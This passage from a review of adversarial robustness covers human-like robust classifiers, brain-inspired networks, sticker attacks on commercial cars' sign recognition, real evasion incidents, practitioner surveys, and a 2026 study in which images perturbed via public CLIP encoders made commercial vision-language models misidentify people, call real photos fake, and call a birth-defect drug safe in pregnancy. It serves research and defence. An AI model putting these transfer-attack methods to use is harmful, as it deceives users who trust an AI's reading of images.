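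Adversarial training can also make networks less like people. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) describes an experiment that added noise to images at different levels of detail, from coarse to fine, to find where it disrupts recognition. People were sensitive to noise in a band one octave wide, in which the finest detail is twice as fine as the coarsest. The band for networks was two to four times as wide, so they made errors because of noise that people could ignore. Adversarial training made the networks more robust but widened the band further.

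### Pictures made to split robust classifiers

In November 2026, Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust classifiers divide pictures into the same categories as people do. They used controversial stimuli, pictures designed to make two classifiers disagree. Their four main classifiers, ResNet-101, ViT-B, ConvNeXt-L and Swin-L, were all adversarially trained on ImageNet at 4/255.

For each picture, the experimenters chose two classifiers and gave each a different target class, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. They then searched for a picture x that minimised

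−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x)

where p₁(A | x) is the first classifier's probability for its target A, and p₂(B | x) is the second's for its target B. The sum is close to zero only when each classifier is confident in its own target. The search did not change pixels directly. It adjusted the inputs to BigGAN, a network that generates pictures, so the results usually contained something like an object. It also used no gradients, so a classifier could not have defeated it by hiding them.

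Four classifiers form six pairs, and eight classes form 56 ordered pairs of targets. Keeping the three most controversial pictures for each combination gave 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 pictures. Sixty people each judged 168 of them without a time limit, choosing between the two target classes and stating how confident they were. Ten people judged each picture.

| Classifiers and pictures | Classifiers' agreement with a person | Human comparison |
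|---|---|---|
| Each of the four, on pictures made to split it from another | 48.6% to 51.3% | 85.0% to 86.8% (majority of nine other people) |
| 17 other robust classifiers, on all pictures | 60.7% to 73.2% | 85.9% (majority of nine other people) |
| Average of the same 17 | 67.3% | 81.3% (one other person) |

The scores in the first row resemble blind guessing because the choice of pictures fixed their average in advance. The two classifiers being compared disagreed on every picture, so each human answer matched exactly one of them, and their scores had to add up to 100%. The four classifiers therefore had to average about 50%, however human-like they were. Two weather forecasters who each predict rain correctly on 95% of days would also average 50% on the days when they disagree.

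The way the pictures were selected did not determine how often people would agree with each classifier. If one classifier had closely matched people's categories, people would have sided with it on most of its pictures. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored between 85% and 88%. People's real answers split fairly evenly for every pair of classifiers, with neither getting more than 57.9%. So none of the four is much closer to people than the others on these pictures, and for each one the search found many pictures that it classified differently from most people. The scores do not measure how common such pictures are.

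Reznik and colleagues also report scores near 50% on pictures where all ten people agreed and on answers that people marked as certain. These results rule out mere guessing, but the same arithmetic determines the average here too.

The other 17 classifiers provide a fairer test because nobody chose the pictures to exploit their errors. These classifiers came from the RobustBench leaderboard, and the researchers left out close relatives of the four used to make the pictures. The 17 agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the classifiers got a little over halfway from chance to the human level. The four main classifiers did about as well on pictures made with other pairs, at 64.6% to 72.0%.

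Even this comparison may favour people somewhat, because the search looked for pictures on which robust classifiers disagree, and nobody searched for pictures on which people disagree. The 17 may also share some weaknesses with the four, since they had similar training. But the 17 agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, so they do not all follow one alternative set of categories.

Among these 17, agreement with people was not significantly related to robust accuracy. The sample was small and all 17 were already fairly robust, so the experiment could have missed a modest relationship. It also included no ordinary classifiers, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought the 17 closer to people. Earlier work suggests that adversarial training does have this effect. In 2020, Golan and colleagues made small pictures on which ordinary and adversarially trained networks disagreed,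 and people tended to agree with the adversarially trained networks. This fits the results on metamers and the finding that images made with robust networks strongly affect people. Adversarial training appears to move networks part of the way towards human vision, but the leaderboard score does not measure how far they have moved.

### Building networks to be more like the brain

Other researchers build features of biological vision into networks and test whether this makes them more robust. In 2020, Dapello and colleagues introduced VOneNet, which puts a simulation of the primary visual cortex, or V1, in front of an ordinary network. V1 is the first part of the cortex to process most signals from the eyes. The simulation uses fixed filters that respond to edges of particular sizes and angles, and adds random noise to their responses. The team reported that it made networks more robust to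 both attacks and ordinary distortions.

Hoak and colleagues could not run AutoAttack on seven networks of this kind because the design interferes with gradients, and they suspect that earlier tests overestimated its robustness. This does not show that the networks are fragile, but VOneNet's random noise could be hiding its gradients, as happened in several defences that were later broken, so it still needs to be tested with an adaptive attack.

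The benefit may also have little to do with the brain. Feather and colleagues compared a VOneNet version of AlexNet with a version that has no simulated cortex but smooths the signal before each reduction in resolution, which prevents false patterns. In their tests the two were equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet. The version with smoothing had much more recognisable metamers than the VOneNet version.

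Training networks on brain recordings tests the connection more directly, because it deliberately changes how closely they resemble the brain. According to *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), networks trained to match responses in monkeys' inferior temporal cortex became more robust to attacks, and their answers agreed more with people's. Hoak and colleagues describe a similar gain in robustness from training on mouse brain recordings. But the 2025 paper adds that adversarially trained networks may not use human-like features unless their training specifically encourages it.

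Muttenthaler and colleagues trained networks to match human judgments of which objects are similar. *Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* (2026) reports that this improved predictions of brain activity without harming performance on other tasks. It also cites Sucholutsky and Griffiths, who argued that a network aligned with people should learn new classes better from a few examples. Both properties are useful, but they are different from resistance to small image changes designed to fool a network.

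Harmonisation trains a network to rely on the parts of a picture that people find most informative, such as an animal's face. Feng, Linsley and colleagues, in *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, measured the smallest change that altered each network's answer and checked whether it fell on those parts. Among ordinary networks, those with higher ImageNet accuracy needed a larger change to alter their answers, but the change fell less on the parts that matter to people. Harmonisation and adversarial training both made the required change larger and moved it towards those parts, and harmonised networks also kept their ImageNet accuracy. These results depend on the attack, which may have missed smaller changes.

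Lu and colleagues imitated human development instead. Newborns have blurred vision with little contrast or colour, and it sharpens over years. The researchers adjusted the training images to match measurements of human vision from birth to age 25, so the network started with poor images and progressed to clear ones. In one version, each pass through the data represented two months of life. The training data contained no adversarial images.

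The networks became much more sensitive to shape. One version reached a shape bias of 0.90, within the human range, compared with 0.34 for ordinary training. The best version recognised 36.2% of the hidden objects. Contrast had the largest effect, with a shape bias of 0.73 when only its development was simulated, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Presenting the same stages in random order produced a weaker shape bias.

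These networks were also more resistant to attack. At the highest strength tested, their accuracy under PGD was 39%, compared with 11% for an ordinary network. Training them took less than a quarter of the computing time of adversarial training. The attack was probably weaker than the standard test, which usually reduces an ordinary network's accuracy to about zero. Lu and colleagues also count random noise as a black-box attack. Their networks often withstood it better than adversarially trained ones did, but random noise is a poor test of resistance to a determined attacker.

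### The comparison of 144 networks

Experiments that test one training method at a time do not settle whether more human-like networks are generally more robust. Hoak and colleagues compared 144 networks using 105 Brain-Score benchmarks. Neural benchmarks compare a network's activations with brain recordings, and behavioural ones compare its answers with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure performance on tasks such as recognising distorted pictures. They averaged each network's scores for each type of benchmark and measured its robust accuracy with AutoAttack.

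The table gives R², the share of the variation in robust accuracy that a straight-line relationship with the average score accounts for.

| Benchmarks | L∞ 0.25/255 | L∞ 0.5/255 | L∞ 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| Behavioural | 5.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Engineering | 19.4% | 7.4% | 2.3% |

A network's average similarity to people or to the brain therefore barely predicts its robustness, especially at the largest perturbation budget tested. Even that budget is only a quarter of the usual one for ImageNet. Hoak and colleagues chose small budgets because larger ones would have reduced many networks' accuracy to zero and left nothing to compare.

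Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better. At 1/255, the best neural predictor was how closely a network matches the responses of V2, the brain's second visual area, to natural textures. The most consistent engineering predictors were benchmarks that measure the preference for shape over texture. Many behavioural scores correlated negatively with robustness at the two larger budgets. One possible reason is that adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures and some distorted ones, which could make a network's answers less like people's. With 105 benchmarks, about five would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance by chance at any one budget, so the individual results need confirmation on other networks.

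Hoak and colleagues found that the robust networks had similar benchmark scores, while the fragile ones varied widely. They infer that particular kinds of alignment lead to robustness and suggest training networks to score well on the benchmarks that measure them. But their sample includes adversarially trained networks, which would be among the most robust and might resemble each other because of their shared training. To test whether alignment causes robustness, researchers would have to raise the relevant scores without using attacks in training and then measure robustness. Lu and colleagues have raised shape bias this way, but researchers would still have to test these networks with AutoAttack at 4/255, alongside adversarially trained networks of the same design.

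## Attacks and failures in deployed image systems

In the benchmarks, the attacker knows everything about the model but may change each pixel only slightly. People who attack real products usually know much less about the model but can make much larger changes, so benchmark scores may overstate some dangers and miss others.

### Whether small changes match real attackers

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product whose attackers would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original. They could not find a convincing one. The attackers they did find had looser limits:

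- Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to keep the fight watchable, but can crop the picture or film a television screen.
- Someone on a list of banned visitors has to look like an ordinary person to the guards, but can wear any disguise.
- A spammer has to deliver an advertisement, but can design the image from scratch.
- A thief with a stolen phone can show its face-recognition camera anything at all.

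Papers on defences often used the example of a subtly altered stop sign. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works against every model. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defences of the time made this easier because they increased errors on unaltered images. Gilmer and colleagues tried crude changes on a digit classifier by Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had broken within its L∞ limit. Altering only the background of each digit reduced the classifier's accuracy to zero. Drawing random lines across the digits produced an error after a median of six attempts.

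In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) make a similar case from evidence about actual attackers. They report that attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have not made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They also found that researchers rarely consider how much money and human effort an attack takes. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at the main security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

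Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2018 critique, disagreed with part of it. He thought that the number of errors matters less to an attacker than how easy they are to find and repeat. He proposed choosing between models according to how often attackers are likely to be present. If attackers have altered a share p of the images that a classifier receives, its overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

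On the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the adversarially trained network from 2018 does better than the ordinary one only if p is above about 15%. For the 2024 record holder, the threshold is about 1.5%, or 8% compared with an ordinary classifier that makes no errors on unaltered images. Better training has therefore weakened the objection about ordinary errors, but only for attacks within the budget.

The usual reply to the critique is that small changes are a minimal test. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. This is sound for any attacker who can alter a picture freely, since that attacker can make small changes too. But it doesn't mean that a company should fix this weakness first, because a video service that people can evade by cropping the picture gains little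 from resisting faint noise.

### Altered road signs

Physical attacks are harder than digital ones because the attacker cannot control the camera's distance and angle or the lighting. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists printed eyeglass frames that misled face recognition among the first successful physical attacks. Researchers later fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers. In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* reported the first successful attack on a commercial system, using altered signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving.

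Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general. They borrowed or rented four recent models from leading brands and drove them towards stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs on an empty rooftop car park. They designed stickers to stop the cars from recognising the signs, using two public object detectors and without access to the cars' software.

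Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, so there were five combinations of car and sign. With three published attacks and two detectors, this made 30 tests, each repeated three times.

| Attack | Success on other research models, according to the original paper | Successful tests on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
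| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and both attacks worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. FTE had done best in the laboratory and had fooled one unnamed commercial car, but it failed every time in these tests. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild all three attacks because the code was not public, but poor copies probably don't explain the low success rate, since their versions did about as well as the originals or better on the original research models.

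They suggest that the cars' memory is a major reason for the failures. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, even when the experimenters then hid it for a minute, and forgot it only after driving past. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work at every moment when the car might recognise it. To make a false sign appear, it has to work only once. If there are n such moments and the attack works at each with independent probability q, the chances of success are

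hiding a sign: qⁿ

making a false sign appear: 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a car has ten independent chances to detect a sign and remembers any sign it detects, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time at each chance keeps it hidden on only 35% of drives. An attack that makes a false sign appear 10% of the time at each chance succeeds on 65% of drives. Neighbouring video frames are not independent, so the real difference is smaller, but researchers had usually reported an average over frames, which ignores memory. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rate of some attacks fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

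However, memory cannot explain every failed attack on the road. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. The manufacturers' networks may differ too much from the public detectors for most attacks to transfer.

The test also made hiding a sign harder than it would be in traffic. At 5 mph, the speed limit of the car park, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the 50-metre approach, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so the attack had to keep working for longer. Wang and colleagues ran all the tests on sunny afternoons. They estimate that their results apply to a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023, but this figure includes every model sold by the brands they tested, and they tested only one model per brand. They recorded what the dashboard displayed and did not measure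 whether the car braked.

### Documented incidents

People evade deployed image systems, but the known cases are very different from laboratory attacks. NIST describes two cases from face recognition. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, a company that verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, many of them aimed at pandemic unemployment benefits. People wore masks, used deepfakes, or held up pictures and videos of someone else. In a later case, US prosecutors said a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million fraud.

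Gilmer and colleagues report that pirates crop videos and re-film screens to get past copyright detectors. For phishing, Apruzzese and colleagues obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to analyze the appearance of web pages. Human analysts review the pages it cannot classify confidently. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues give a figure of about 9,000 such pages for July 2022, while NIST gives 4,600. Most were unlike anything in the training data. In 100 pages that the researchers identified as adversarial, the attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

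Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harmful failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples in the narrow sense. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world attacks, most of them from MITRE's ATLAS catalogue, and found that academics had carried out some of them without malice and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

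These records show that wigs and cropped images are enough to make deployed systems fail, but they are much weaker evidence that subtler attacks do not occur. ID.me could count only the attempts it noticed. The phishing sample consists of pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A well-optimised attack would make the detector classify a page as genuine with high confidence, so no analyst would see it. Apruzzese and colleagues write "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

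There are still good reasons to expect such attacks to be rare. An attacker will normally choose the easiest method that works, and *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that adversarial examples are only one option. Many products also hide the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detection as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large numbers of repeated attempts, and the final decision is delayed, so a spammer gets little of the feedback that a query-based attack needs.

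### What practitioners know and defend against

*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest of the recent surveys, in which 271 people who build AI systems, most of them in Europe and North America, answered questions about what outsiders can do with those systems. Only 4.1% said outsiders had access to both the model and its inputs, which a white-box attack requires. The share reporting enough access for a black-box attack, which does not require access to the model itself, was 34.6%.

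Respondents tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number. About 37% allowed none, 16% allowed fewer than 100, and 16% set no limit. Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with eleven published black-box attacks, eight of which needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents had set a limit in that range, but systems with higher limits or no limit are open to these attacks too. By the researchers' count, about 29% of respondents allowed at least 100 queries.

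The 4.1% figure may also understate the danger. Nearly half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tune a model from someone else. If that model is public, an attacker can download it and use it as a close substitute for the product. However, the survey covers all kinds of AI, and many respondents work with small tables of numbers instead of images.

Practitioners' awareness of security risks appears to be low, although the evidence is patchy. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, seven knew convolutional networks, the standard type for images, but only four of the eight saw possible security problems in them. People with a background in cybersecurity were more concerned about attacks, but a background in machine learning made no clear difference.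 Twelve people are too few to establish either result, but Kakkad and colleagues cite larger studies with similar findings. In one, most machine-learning engineers and incident responders at 28 organisations lacked the skills to secure their systems. In another, 72 practitioners generally put functionality ahead of security.

According to *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025), most research on attacks deals with evasion, the category that includes adversarial examples, while practitioners worry most about poisoned training data and stolen models. There is less evidence about the defences they use. Anderson (2021), then at Microsoft, reported in *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* that almost 90% of companies and government bodies in a survey, now more than five years old, said they were not equipped to protect their models.

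### General-purpose vision-language models

Much image recognition now takes place in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in ordinary text. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model uses to write the answer. Companies keep many of these models secret, but attackers can use public encoders such as CLIP to design adversarial images that may transfer to the secret models.

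In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reported that pictures altered using public models can also fool leading commercial ones. The researchers altered pictures so that several public CLIP models gave them nearly the same internal representation as a different target. They deliberately used standard methods, mostly with a perturbation budget of 8/255. In the most systematic test, they altered photographs of ten public figures, each towards each of the other nine, and asked four models who was in the resulting 90 images.

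| Model | Named the real person | Named the attacker's target |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 4.4% | 54.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 12.2% | 48.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.6% | 22.2% |

GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are missing from the table because they decline to identify people, but they made errors in another test. The researchers altered eight photographs of famous historical events towards the words "fake news" and asked the models whether the events were real. Claude called them fake in 37.5% of trials, GPT in 67.5% and Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview in every trial. These results are harder to interpret than the misidentified faces, because a model that calls such a photograph manipulated is partly right.

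With a larger budget of 32/255, the researchers altered a picture of an acne drug that can cause birth defects so that it resembled a supplement for pregnant women. Claude, GPT, Grok, Qwen and Llama said in all five trials that the drug was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the acne drug. The test used one pair of products. The researchers chose the larger budget because pictures with prominent text are harder to attack, probably because the models can read the text.

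Specialised filters also failed. Two commercial services had flagged ten explicit photographs with average confidence above 98%. After the researchers altered the photographs in 100 ways, neither service flagged any of them.

Transfer was far more successful here than with the road signs. The models received the altered pixels directly, whereas a car's camera photographs a printed sign from a changing distance. The researchers suggest that different image encoders also share low-level representations. Earlier work they cite found that pictures designed to make a model break its rules transfer much less reliably. A real attacker could have a higher success rate by trying several versions in private and publishing one that works. But the researchers chose the source and target pictures by hand, so an arbitrary pair might work less often.

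They present these attacks as an answer to the complaint that nobody needs subtle changes. A person who asks a chatbot to check a photograph assumes that it sees what they see, and an obvious alteration would give the attack away. This use is more realistic than the altered stop sign, but the altered picture still does not have to be indistinguishable from the original, because the person never sees the original. It only has to look ordinary, so a pixel budget is still a poor description of the attacker's limits.

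Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not prevent these errors, because they begin in the encoder, which misrecognises the picture before the model answers. A more direct remedy would be to fine-tune the encoder adversarially, so that an attacked picture keeps nearly the same representation as the original. Results from the best adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers suggest that this could help a good deal, but those classifiers still fail on about three in ten pictures at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half that used against the chatbots. Outside researchers cannot try this on closed products, because they cannot retrain the encoders.

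Longer reasoning is not a reliable protection either. ChatGPT 5.4 in its thinking mode called altered photographs of the moon landing and the September 11 attacks fake. These individual examples do not compare the same model at different lengths of reasoning, so longer reasoning may still help somewhat. It should help most when the model can check the image against independent evidence. A web search may not supply that evidence, since Google's reverse image search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.
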